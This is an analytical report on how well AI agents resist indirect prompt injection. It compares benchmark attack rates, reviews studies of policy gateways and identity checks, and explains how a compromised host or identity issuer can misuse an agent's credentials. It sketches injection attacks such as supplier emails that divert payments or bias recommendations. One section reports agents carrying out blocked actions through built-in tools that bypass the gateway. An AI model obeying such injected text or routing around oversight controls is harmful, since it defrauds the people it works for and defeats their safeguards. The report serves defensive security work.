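PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, tests the newest models together in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark. It took tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional work, and planted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. In one task, an agent analyzes a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacks aim at serious harm, such as data theft and ransomware. All models ran at medium effort, and the results are for k = 5, which usually means five tries per case.

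| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with added safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
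| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach, k = 5 | 2.4% | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach, k = 5 | 4.3% | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach, k = 5 | 7.6% | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach, k = 5 | 10.0% | PromptArmor |

#### Direct and indirect attacks

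The best reported results are for direct attacks. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of these, and its failure rate against indirect attacks was nearly 300 times its failure rate against direct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar gap, failing in about 0.05 percent of direct attacks. GPT-Red generated those direct attacks, and OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to improve its models, so the figure may partly reflect earlier exposure to GPT-Red's attacks.

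#### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.87 percent chance of success per attempt against GPT-6 Sol would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that this calculation is too pessimistic. Starting from 17.8 percent, it predicts 86 percent after ten attempts and near certainty after 200, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6 percent. Attempts are evidently not independent, since attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others however often the attacker tries.

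An average attack success rate of 3 percent could mean that each company faces a small risk, or that a few attacks work nearly everywhere. A company whose assistant happens to be in a resistant scenario is safer than the average suggests. But an email that works on one company's accounts assistant may also work at most other companies that use the same model and a similar setup.

#### Comparing one test with another

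Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77 percent of the time in OpenAI's tests and 33.3 percent of the time in FrontierBreach. At OpenAI's rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 17 percent of the time, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. PromptArmor set out to build attacks that work on the strongest models, and it has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, while OpenAI has an interest in showing that they are not. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular company will lose money, and TechRepublic says the same of OpenAI's percentages.

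FrontierBreach is more useful for comparing models because they were all tested on the same benchmark, but its margins of error are still wide. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5.8 to 14.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 3.8 to 11.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra, so the order of those two could easily be due to chance. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval ends at 4.6 percent, below the lower bound of Fable 5.2's.

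Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on the benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains that the company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which guards against models scoring well because they have seen the answers.

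People may also find attacks that a fixed benchmark lacks. Dziemian (2026) describes a public contest that Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes and with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. To win, an attacker had to hijack the agent and keep the user from noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

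### How far resistance has improved

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an early program of testing with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defense. SecurityBrief reported that simple defenses did well against fixed attacks but less well against adaptive ones. SecurityWeek reported that the success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario fell from 99.8 percent on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6 percent on Gemini 2.5.

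In NIST's agent-hijacking test from the same year, existing attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time and newly developed ones 81 percent. A low success rate can therefore result from weak attacks as well as from a strong model.

FrontierBreach gives better evidence of progress because it tested different generations of models on the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded 22.4 percent of the time against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 2.4 percent against Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate was 91.4 percent for Grok 4.5 and 33.3 percent for Grok 4.7. But it rose from 31.4 percent for Kimi K3 to 50.0 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a newer model is not automatically safer. Resistance seems to improve when a developer works on it.

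A company also can't assume that its models will resist attacks as well as the best ones do. Attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of cases across the original 21 models in FrontierBreach, and many of the cheaper and open-weight models that companies use for routine work scored far worse than the leaders.

### The call for a layer outside the model

In March 2026, organizations sent NIST more than 80 substantive comments in response to its request for information on agent security. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarize them in *Securing AI Agent Systems* and find a consensus that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike argued for at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited studies in which adaptive attacks got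 past published defenses more than 90 percent of the time.

Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security software, so their support for guardrails outside the model is less telling than the Frontier Model Forum's. The Forum represents large AI developers, and by supporting these guardrails it in effect conceded that its members' models can't resist prompt injection well enough on their own. But developers could also benefit from this position, because if safety depends on a layer outside the model, more of the responsibility falls on the company that deploys the agent.

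The 90 percent figure describes published defenses under determined attack. The 2026 results for the strongest models are far better, but they still support adding an outside layer. Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure requires 99.9 to 99.999 percent reliability. They were writing about reliability in general, not resistance to attack, but as a rough comparison, GPT-6 Sol's 97.13 percent would fall well short of even the lower figure.

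Wallsten and Oh Lam worry that if NIST's guidance favors a particular kind of enforcement layer, courts, insurers and government buyers may come to expect it even though the guidance is voluntary. That would give an advantage to the companies that already sell it. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small ones.

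### What fixed rules cannot do

Rules outside the model have costs of their own, and the tests of models do not measure them.

These guardrails can block legitimate work. Tracking the sources of data makes this worse over time, because anything derived from untrusted data also becomes untrusted. If the assistant summarizes a supplier's email, the summary is untrusted, and so is a payment schedule based on it. After a few hours, nearly everything the assistant has produced may carry the label "supplier email". The company then has to accept constant refusals, have people review and clear the data, or make exceptions, each of which can let an attacker's text through.

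Programmers can also write the rules incorrectly. A rule that matches suppliers by name may match the wrong company when two have similar names. A rule that limits single payments may not cover a tool that makes payments in batches. A deterministic system repeats such a mistake every time, so an attacker who finds it can rely on it, whereas a model's errors are harder to predict. But a programmer can read the rule, find the mistake and correct it, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

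Training a model to resist injection can also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much better than its predecessor at refusing malicious requests in a set of coding tests related to cybersecurity, but that it also refused legitimate ones more often. Those tests covered users' requests rather than injected text, but a model trained hard against injection could similarly ignore a supplier's genuine correction.

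The most serious limit of rules is that they cannot judge what a text means. Suppose a manager asks her AI assistant which of three suppliers to keep, and one supplier has put an instruction in its email telling the assistant to describe the other two as unreliable. The assistant writes a biased recommendation, and the manager acts on it. No tool call breaks a rule, since the assistant was supposed to read the emails and write to the manager. Labels could show that the recommendation draws on suppliers' emails, but she already knew that. Only a model or a person who reads the emails critically has much chance of noticing the problem.

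A list of approved accounts already stops a prompt injection from diverting payments to other accounts, so the model's own resistance to injection matters more for the amounts, messages and recommendations that the rules have to allow.

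## Measured effects of identity checks on injection attacks

Measuring how much identity checks help against prompt injection requires running the same attacks with and without them while keeping every other control the same. Two 2026 studies come close. One compares six sets of controls on 2,000 computer-generated requests, without a live model. The other tests a working gateway with live models, but on far fewer attacks.

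### Six sets of controls on the same requests

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, built a prototype in which the agent only proposes actions and a separate control plane decides whether to carry them out. Their rule for a request *x* is:

Execute(x) ⇔ A(x) ∧ P(x) ∧ V(x) ∧ (R(x) ≤ τ)

In words, a request runs if and only if it passes all four of these tests:

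- **A, the credential.** An issuer signs a token that names the request, the caller's role and the caller's tenant (the customer organization whose data it may use). The control plane verifies the signature. The token does not mention the action or the resource.
- **P, the policy.** The tool must be on the list for the caller's role, only administrators may touch restricted data, the caller and the data must belong to the same tenant, and a delegated request needs a trust score of at least 0.65.
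- **V, the attestation.** The program that would carry out the action presents evidence that its code is the expected version.
- **R, the risk score.** A number from 0 to 100 must not exceed a threshold τ (tau), which the researchers set at 75.

The paper's data came from a custom generator that produced 907 benign requests and 1,093 adversarial ones in eight families. Each request is a record with fields such as role, tool, tenant and trust, and contains no text for a model to read. A "prompt injection" in this data is a record that combines a sensitive tool with a high prompt-risk score.

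| Controls | Attacks blocked, of 1,093 | Prompt injections blocked, of 206 | Legitimate requests refused, of 555 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 737 | 105 | 0 |
| Role-based access control and tenant check | 790 | 105 | 0 |
| Full policy and risk score | 815 | 110 | 26 |
| Policy, risk and credential check | 823 | 110 | 26 |
| Policy, risk and attestation check | 823 | 110 | 26 |
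| All of the above | 823 | 110 | 26 |

(The last column has 555 requests because the other 352 benign ones ask for something the caller is not allowed to have.)

The credential check raised the number of attacks caught from 815 to 823 out of 1,093, an increase of 0.73 percentage points. All eight additional attacks were in the credential-compromise family, where the policy had already caught the other 93 of 101 requests. Six carried a token signed with an attacker's key, and two carried a valid token taken from another request. Everything else about them looked legitimate, so only a cryptographic check could catch them.

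The policy and risk score blocked 110 of 206 prompt injections and let through the other 96, or 46.6 percent. Adding the credential check, the attestation check or both stopped none of those 96.

This result follows from the formula, because an injected agent sends its request with its own valid token from its own unaltered software, which makes both A and V true. The rule then depends only on P and R, so better credentials cannot change the outcome. The generator gave bad credentials only to the credential-compromise family, so the experiment could hardly have produced a different result. The experiment is still a fair model of the diverted invoice payment.

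### How much the percentages mean

The 46.6 percent is a property of the generated data, and Ali and colleagues warn against reading it as a real-world success rate. The 96 injections that got through all ask for a permitted tool, at a permitted level of sensitivity, in the caller's own tenant. The only thing that could give them away is the risk score:

R(x) = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 0.20 × 100(1 − t)

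Here *t* is the trust score, from 0 to 1. The maximum prompt risk of 100 adds only 35 points. A fully trusted request can exceed 75 only if user risk and compliance risk together add more than 40 of their possible 45 points, and the generator draws user risk at random. Only 2.7 percent of the adversarial requests scored above 75.

A lower threshold τ is stricter, so it blocks more attacks but also refuses more legitimate requests. Lowering τ from 75 to 60 blocked 92 more attacks and refused 77 more of the 555 legitimate requests. At 25, the system blocked nearly every attack but refused nine in ten legitimate requests.

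The gain of eight depends just as much on the mix of attacks, and it would have been larger if the generator had produced more forged credentials with otherwise normal details. Across ten generated data sets, the gain averaged 0.8 percentage points. The researchers also left out some credential attacks that the prototype would not stop. It keeps no record of used tokens, so it would accept an exact copy of an earlier request, and it would accept anything signed with a stolen key. The study therefore gives no general estimate of how much credential checks help.

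### Separating bad credentials from altered software

In the main data, all eight requests with a bad credential also came from altered software, so either check alone could catch them all. Ali and colleagues therefore generated these requests again, assigning the two faults independently. Each new request had one or both faults.

Over ten data sets, 92 such requests passed the policy. The credential check caught 61 of them and the attestation check caught 58. Both checks caught 27, only the credential check caught 34, and only the attestation check caught 31, so together they caught all 92.

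A company that checks credentials therefore still has a reason to check software, and vice versa. The perfect combined score is weaker evidence, because every request had at least one of the two faults that the checks look for. The test also simulated attestation with a shared secret key instead of hardware, so it covers how the control plane handles a bad report but not whether an intruder could fake a good one.

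### Replaying the AgentDojo benchmark

Ali and colleagues also tested their approach on attacks that others had written. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for agents that read untrusted data. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a separate set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker goal in the same environment.

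After each run, code checks the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent's task and the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They report the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the attack success rate.

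Ali and colleagues did not run an agent on these tasks. AgentDojo supplies reference tool calls for the user tasks and for many of the attacker goals, and the researchers passed these calls to a gateway to see which it would refuse. This imitates an agent that obeys every injection. The gateway applied two rules:

- **Destination.** A recipient, account number, web address or similar destination must appear in the user's request or in the organization's directory.
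- **Intent.** For risky actions such as deleting files or changing a password, the user's request must contain a matching word.

| Environment | Attacker goals blocked, of those judged | Pairs not judged | User tasks unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 238 of 240 | 320 | 40 of 40 |
| Travel | 79 of 120 | 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Banking | 143 of 144 | 0 | 15 of 16 |
| Slack | 63 of 84 | 21 | 16 of 21 |
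| Total | 523 of 588 | 361 | 91 of 97 |

The gateway blocked the attacker's goal in 88.9 percent of the pairs that the researchers could judge. They could not judge 361 of the 949 pairs. For 340 of these, AgentDojo has no reference calls for the attacker's goal, and the other 21 only involve visiting a web address. The overall rate would be 55 percent if the gateway missed all 361 and 93 percent if it blocked them all. Of the pairs they could not judge, 320 are in the workspace environment, which has grown from 240 pairs in the benchmark's first version to 560. That is also an increase of 320, so the pairs they could not judge there are probably the newer ones.

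The gateway's two rules compare the contents of a call with the user's request and with a list of known destinations, and neither checks identity. The same agent is acting for the same user before and after the injection, and the gateway would make the same decisions without verifying any signatures. A list of approved accounts would work similarly for the accounts assistant, and the near-perfect banking result supports using such lists for payments.

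The attacks these rules miss have no suspicious destination. In Slack, the attacker wants the agent to send a phishing link to a real colleague, whose address is in the directory. In the travel environment, the attacker wants a calendar entry or a hotel review. In five of the six affected user tasks, the agent must look up someone's email address on a web page and invite them to Slack.

The replay counts a goal as blocked if the gateway refuses at least one of its reference calls. A live agent might try another route after a refusal. Ali and colleagues point out that it might also use the reason given for the refusal to get an address added to the directory.

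### Signed messages in aiAuthZ

The second study does use live models. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. With the accounts assistant, it would work like this:

1. The finance manager sends her request, and software on her side signs it with a secret key that she shares with the gateway. The signature covers her user ID, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number that works only once.
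2. The gateway verifies the signature, rejects messages outside a five-minute window and rejects any number it has seen before. It then records her as the session's active user. Nobody else can send messages in that session.
3. The model reads the mailbox and proposes a payment. The runtime sends the proposed call to the gateway with the identifier of the manager's latest message.
4. The gateway looks up who sent that message and applies its policy. The policy covers which roles may use the tool, which files, web addresses and recipients are acceptable, and how often the agent may call it. The gateway refuses any tool that the policy does not list.
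5. If the call passes, a credential broker on the gateway's side replaces a placeholder with the real payment credential and forwards the call.

Because the policy and the credentials are on another machine, an agent that has read a malicious email cannot rewrite the first or leak the second. (The gateway holds a copy of the manager's key, so it could forge her signature. Its log is good evidence for the company but weaker evidence for an outsider.)

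An email that poses as the manager gains no authority because it lacks her signature, but an email announcing new bank details can still lead to a payment under her name. Kodathala acknowledges that the signature is decisive when the attacker and the active user are different people, but that only the rules on arguments and frequency can stop an injection that acts with the user's own authority.

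### Fifteen models and a fall to zero

Kodathala adapted eight attack scenarios from *Agents of Chaos* and ran each one five times on each of 15 models. Kodathala recorded an attempt if a model made at least one dangerous tool call in the five runs, so the results show whether a model can fail but not how often it does.

The models varied widely in how many attacks they refused. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, Claude Opus 4.8 refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three. Qwen3 Max completed only four scenarios because its provider limited requests, and it refused one. Altogether, the models attempted the dangerous action in 44 of 116 combinations of model and scenario. With the gateway in place, none of the 44 attempts succeeded.

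That fall to zero was nearly automatic because the test registered the caller as a non-owner and every scenario required a tool that the policy reserves for owners. The gateway would have refused those calls whatever the model or the attacker had written, and a short script that sent the same calls would have got the same result. Kodathala acknowledges this and says the result is valuable because a company gets the same decision whichever model it uses.

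The test does not cover the case that matters most for the accounts assistant. In that case, the caller is the owner and the malicious text is in data she asked the agent to read, so the role check would pass.

### Nine cases with and without identity

The strongest evidence for identity checks comes from an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Kodathala ran nine cases based on *Agents of Chaos* through three versions of the policy logic.

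| Version | Cases blocked, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Caller identity and rules on arguments | 9 |
| Rules on arguments only | 4 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 |

In the five cases where the first two versions differ, someone other than the owner asks for an action with a tool that the owner legitimately uses, such as the command line. Unless the requester's identity is verified, the policy has to either allow the tool for everyone or forbid it for everyone. Verification lets the policy refuse the other person's request while still allowing the owner's.

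Identity checks stop some attacks that rely on deceiving the model, specifically those in which an outsider talks to the agent and pretends to have the owner's authority. This situation is common for agents in shared chat channels, but it doesn't include attacks through emails that an agent reads while working for its owner.

Nine cases from one earlier study, reconstructed by the designer of the winning system, are too few to say how often identity would help elsewhere. The weaker versions are also Kodathala's own simplifications of two published designs. The version with only argument rules imitates the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking tool calls before they run, which Uchibeke introduced in *Before the Tool Call* (2026). The version with only delegation tokens imitates the protocol in Prakash's *AIP* (2026), which reports that the protocol rejected all 600 attacks in its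 own evaluation. The imitation blocked none of the nine attacks here, which Kodathala notes reflects a difference in purpose, because a delegation protocol normally works alongside a policy engine. The gap between the two results also suggests that they may depend on who chose the attacks.

### A banking test in which identity added nothing

Kodathala also ran two live models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 pairs of user task and attacker goal in each condition. The gateway's main rule was based on a list of known payees. For comparison, a third condition used spotlighting, a way of marking untrusted text.

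| Model | Defense | Attacks that succeeded, of 20 | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 2 | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0 | 80% | 40% |

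No attack succeeded against either model even without a defense, so the gateway could not lower the attack success rate. It blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes, but it is unclear how many of them would have led to a successful attack.

The payee list blocked the calls. The injection and the user share one identity in these tasks, so the signed messages could not distinguish between them. Kodathala writes that any policy layer with the same list would have blocked the same calls.

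The list reduced task completion without attacks from 100 to 80 percent for both models because the gateway refused one legitimate payment to a new payee. A drop of 20 percentage points from one payment suggests there were only five tasks, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. The zero success rates are also uncertain, since with no successes in 20 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

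The attack was also old. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that AgentDojo and similar benchmarks rely on weak attacks. The same standard attack succeeded 57.7 percent of the time against GPT-4o, but a simple filter, in which a second model cleans each tool result before the agent reads it, reduced that rate to zero. They concluded that benchmarks need attacks that adapt to the defense. This criticism affects Kodathala's live test more than Ali and colleagues' replay, because the replay assumes that every injection has worked.

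### Agents that went around the gateway

A gateway can check only the calls that reach it. Kodathala connected one to two agent runtimes but left the runtimes' own command-line, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with these built-in tools and never called the gateway. The paper does not report how many times this happened, but a single such route lets the model bypass every identity check and payee list.

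Kodathala offers three remedies. A configuration checker can warn the company when overlapping tools are active. Network restrictions can force all of the agent's outbound traffic through the gateway. The third remedy, the broker, is the strongest because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credential to use. For the accounts assistant, the broker would protect the payments service, but a built-in file tool could still read or delete files on the same machine.

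Ali and colleagues rely on the same condition. Their design requires every tool and outside connection to go through the control plane, and their experiments assume that they do.

### Comparing the two studies

Ali and colleagues have the cleaner comparison. They tested every set of controls on the same requests and reported what each layer adds and how many legitimate requests it refuses. The results came out in the same order in all ten data sets. But the researchers wrote both the attacks and the policy, so the policy may suit the attacks unusually well. The study also used no live model, so it does not measure how often an agent would obey an injection or what it would do after a refusal. The researchers have not yet released their code.

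Kodathala's tests include real models and a working connection to a gateway, and the code and transcripts are public. The samples are much smaller, though, and the largest result depends on a caller role that predetermined the outcome.

Neither study ran the most direct test, in which a live agent reads malicious text while working for its real owner and researchers switch only the identity check on and off. Both designs imply that the check would make no difference, but this conclusion rests mostly on how the checks work, and the measurements add little independent confirmation.

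### A perfect score on 174 tests

In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) describe a system in which every call between agents, models, tools and data sources carries a cryptographic signature tied to a policy. They report that the system caught every attack in 174 test cases, with no false alarms.

The 174 cases come from 11 attack patterns in 18 variants, repeated across different agent frameworks, so the number of independent attacks is much smaller than 174. The paper does not break the results down by pattern, count the harmless cases, test the effect of removing one layer at a time, or report how often live models attempted the attacks. It leaves a fuller evaluation to a companion paper.

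Rajagopalan and Rao separate attacks that cryptography makes infeasible from attacks that a policy has to block, and they put prompt injection in the second group. This gives signatures a smaller role than the paper's headline suggests. In their worked example, a poisoned document leads the model to request a file of credentials. The request has a valid signature, but a rule against opening files with such names blocks it.

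### Live tests of rules on payments and arguments

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) is a larger test of the policy layer with live models. It collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into making forbidden payments, then replayed them on 14 models with and without a check on each payment. In the contest levels where the policy allowed only certain recipients, 140 of 76,842 runs without the check sent money to an unapproved recipient. With the check, none of 69,297 runs did, and 25,370 runs still included a permitted payment.

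Of the 187 transfer calls that the check refused, 148 named a recipient who was not on the list. Many of the successful attacks had relied on a forged claim that the recipient had already been verified, which could mislead a model but did not affect a program that compared the recipient with a list. The 140 failures are weaker evidence than they appear, because two contest sessions produced half of them. Uchibeke's company develops the Open Agent Passport. The study did not test ordinary customer requests, and it cautions that a payment to an approved recipient does not show that the person asking was entitled to it, which is what an identity check would address.

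In a test of a live agent using Llama 3.3 70B, *ToolFence* (2026) removed the rules on tool arguments but kept the controls on which tools the agent could use. The attack success rate rose from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. Task completion rose by less than one percentage point, so the rules had barely reduced it in that test.

### Showing verified identities to a model

In all of these systems, software outside the model acts on the result of the check. Giving the result to the model can backfire. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that hand work to four helper agents, one of which has a harmful goal. In one condition, the researchers told the main agent which model each helper was and assured it that this information was genuine.

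Mao and colleagues found that the average score for harm at the end of the task rose in all three runtimes they tested, from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode, from 20.6 to 23.4 in Pi, and by a negligible 0.2 points in OpenClaw. The labels were accurate, but the helper they described was pursuing the attacker's goal, and Mao and colleagues suggest that the verified label made it more credible. They tested only one model, MiniMax-M3, used another model to score the outcomes, and gave no margins of error for the differences.

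## What a compromised host can do with an agent's identity

The tests of identity checks all assumed that the owner controlled the agent's machine. An injected email changes the requests the model sends, but the runtime still handles them as its programmers intended. An intruder who controls the host can change the runtime itself, or take its credentials and bypass the model.

How much an intruder gains depends on how much they control. They may control only the agent process (the running copy of the runtime), everything in the same container or user account, or the whole node (the machine and its operating system). They may also control services on other machines that issue identities or approve tool calls.

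### Copying a key and using it in place

Suppose the private key for the accounts assistant's certificate is in the runtime's memory. An intruder who can read that memory can copy the key and call the payments service from another machine until the certificate expires. A company can prevent this by keeping the key in a security chip or a key-management service, which produces signatures but never releases the key. But the runtime must still be able to request signatures, so an intruder who controls the runtime can request them too.

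In *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part Two)*, Cappos, Gilman and colleagues (2020) saw little benefit in better protecting the signing key on SPIRE's central server, because an intruder on the server could get false identities signed without copying the key.

If an agent's own key can't be copied, every forged request needs a signature from the compromised host, so the company can stop new forgeries by disconnecting that host. Disconnecting it doesn't stop an intruder who has already copied the key. But a copied key can be easier to notice, because the intruder's requests may come from an unfamiliar network address, while requests sent from the compromised host come from the usual one.

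### Inside the agent process

An intruder in the agent process can read whatever the runtime handles, including the manager's messages, the suppliers' emails, the model's output and any credentials in memory. The intruder can also change the text going into and out of the model. They could give the model a request that the manager never made, or replace the account number after the model has proposed a correct payment. They could then show the manager a confirmation with the correct number.

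The model has no reliable way to detect tampering by a compromised host, because everything it reads comes through the runtime. That includes its own name, its instructions, its notes from earlier tasks and the statement that the current user is the finance manager. Running the model on another company's servers makes no difference, since those servers process whatever context they receive. Tags and hashes like those in A2AS don't help either if software on the compromised host computes and checks them.

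If the payments service queried the assistant for its identity, the reply would also pass through the runtime. The reply might come from the model, from a model with altered instructions, or directly from the intruder. An identity that depends on the model therefore gives a remote service no independent proof of who sent the reply.

The payments service can no longer use the runtime's certificate to tell the assistant from the intruder, because both can use the key. It can still detect unusual requests, such as a payment to a new account, a large amount or a burst of activity at night, but it is unlikely to detect a fraudulent payment that resembles the assistant's ordinary work.

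A gateway on another machine still limits what the intruder can do. Kodathala's signed messages prevent the intruder from forging a message from the manager. But the runtime holds the identifier of her latest message, so the intruder could make calls in her name for a limited time after she writes to the assistant. Even then, the gateway would refuse a payment to an account outside its list.

To recover, the company can stop the process, cancel its credentials and start a clean copy. With SPIRE, it can delete the assistant's registration entry so that the server signs no more certificates for it, but SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists no command for cancelling a single certificate already signed. Certificates last an hour by default and tokens five minutes. The reference's sample configuration sets certificates to six hours, and if a company copied it, a thief could use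 a stolen certificate until it expired.

The clean copy may also load instructions or memory files that the intruder changed. It would then have new credentials but still have the intruder's text in its context.

### The container or user account

An intruder with access to the runtime's user account can read every file the account can read, and can start or alter programs that run under it. If the agent has a command line, prompt injection may be enough to gain this access, because the runtime usually executes the agent's commands under that account.

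The intruder may then find credentials for services the assistant has never used, such as the unprotected keys and tokens NIST warns about. If the assistant runs on the manager's laptop under her account, the intruder can also reach her documents and perhaps her saved logins. If the key that signs her messages to a gateway is there too, the gateway can no longer distinguish the intruder's messages from hers.

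A well-configured container limits which identities an intruder can obtain. *Solving the bottom turtle*, a book about SPIFFE and SPIRE, treats every workload as fully untrusted. An intruder in the accounts assistant's container can obtain the assistant's identity, but not that of the payroll program in the next container, because SPIRE does not rely on what a program claims about itself. The book warns that this protection depends on choosing selectors (the facts SPIRE uses to identify a program) that the program cannot manipulate.

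Remote services can detect no more than before, since the requests still carry a genuine identity and come from the expected machine. Monitoring software that runs on the node but outside the container has a better chance, because it might detect an unfamiliar program in the assistant's container or a connection to an address the assistant doesn't normally contact.

Recovery takes more work than restarting the agent. The company has to replace the container or clean the account, then replace every secret the account could read. The second step requires a list of those secrets, which few people will have kept for an assistant they set up in an afternoon.

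### The whole node

An intruder with administrator control of a node controls its kernel, which SPIRE relies on for facts about each program. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used administrator access on a Kubernetes node to get SPIRE's local service to issue them the identity of another program on the node. They then built a tool that collects the identities of all the programs running there, so that defenders can measure their exposure.

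Unit 42 has not seen attackers use the technique, and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that defend against it. Still, the result is unsurprising, because SPIRE's design openly depends on trusting the node. Unit 42 advises companies to avoid selectors that are easy to fake, but also to assume that an intruder with administrator access can get every identity assigned to the node. Planning on that assumption is safer than relying on selectors that are harder to fake.

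A compromise may also expose programs that are not running, because the local service already holds their certificates. *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, 2020) explains that SPIRE stores them in advance so that a failure of the central server causes less disruption.

#### Limiting the loss to one node

A compromised node cannot obtain arbitrary identities, because SPIRE's server gives each node only the identities of programs registered to run on it. SPIFFE describes surviving the compromise of a node as a design goal, and recommends the tightest reasonable restrictions on where each program may run.

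Suppose the company has 20 nodes and 50 programs. If every program may run on every node, an intruder on any node can get all 50 identities. If the accounts assistant and three other finance programs have two nodes to themselves, an intruder on one of those nodes can get only those four identities, and an intruder on any of the other 18 cannot get the assistant's. However, the company can then no longer move the assistant to whichever node has spare capacity.

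The local services on different nodes cannot communicate with one another, which makes it harder for an intruder to spread from one to the next. A company can accidentally weaken this protection by having every local service publish its performance statistics over the network. If the page that publishes them has a flaw, an intruder could exploit it on every service.

#### Deceiving and disrupting other programs

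The accounts assistant also has to check that it is talking to the real payments service. It does this with a trust bundle, the set of public keys it accepts as belonging to genuine issuers. Cappos and colleagues point out that an intruder who tampers with a program's trust bundle can make the program accept false identities. An intruder on the assistant's node could do this to pass off a fake payments service as the real one.

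An intruder can also disrupt service without stealing any identity. A compromised local service could flood the central server with certificate requests, preventing legitimate programs from renewing theirs. A program that cannot verify a caller should refuse it, so an attack on the identity system can stop payments across the company. Cappos and colleagues judged that simple rate limits would largely deal with such flooding. The server now accepts up to 500 signing requests a second from each network address by default.

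#### Banning a node

SPIRE's server can evict a node, which withdraws the node's own identity, or ban it, which also prevents it from enrolling again. Eviction alone may not be enough, because a compromised AWS virtual machine is still a genuine AWS machine and could pass the enrollment check again.

Certificates the intruder has collected from the node remain valid until they expire. To block them immediately, the payments service would have to refuse the assistant's SPIFFE ID, which would also block uncompromised copies of the assistant on other nodes. The intruder may have altered the logs on the compromised machine, so records stored elsewhere are the best guide to which identities to block.

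### The identity issuer

The SPIRE server signs the identities for a trust domain, which is a set of programs that rely on the same issuing keys. An intruder on the server can create a valid certificate for any program in the domain, including the accounts assistant, without access to that program's machine.

Cappos and colleagues scored possible attacks on an early version of SPIRE, using their own estimates of impact and likelihood rather than counts of real attacks. The four highest-scoring attacks all came from the server. Nine of the top ten required no software flaw because they followed from the way SPIRE works. The team considered requiring several parties to cooperate on each signature, but decided the added complexity outweighed the benefit.

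According to CNCF, an intruder who controls the server's database could register new programs or add public keys to the trust bundle. The server would issue identities to the intruder's registered programs as usual, so the intruder wouldn't need to steal the signing key.

CNCF recommends dividing a company into several smaller trust domains, so that the loss of one issuer does not affect the others. SPIFFE's book strongly recommends keeping SPIRE servers on separate hardware from the programs they identify. If a server shared a machine with an agent that can run commands, the agent could reach the issuer for the whole domain by escaping from its container.

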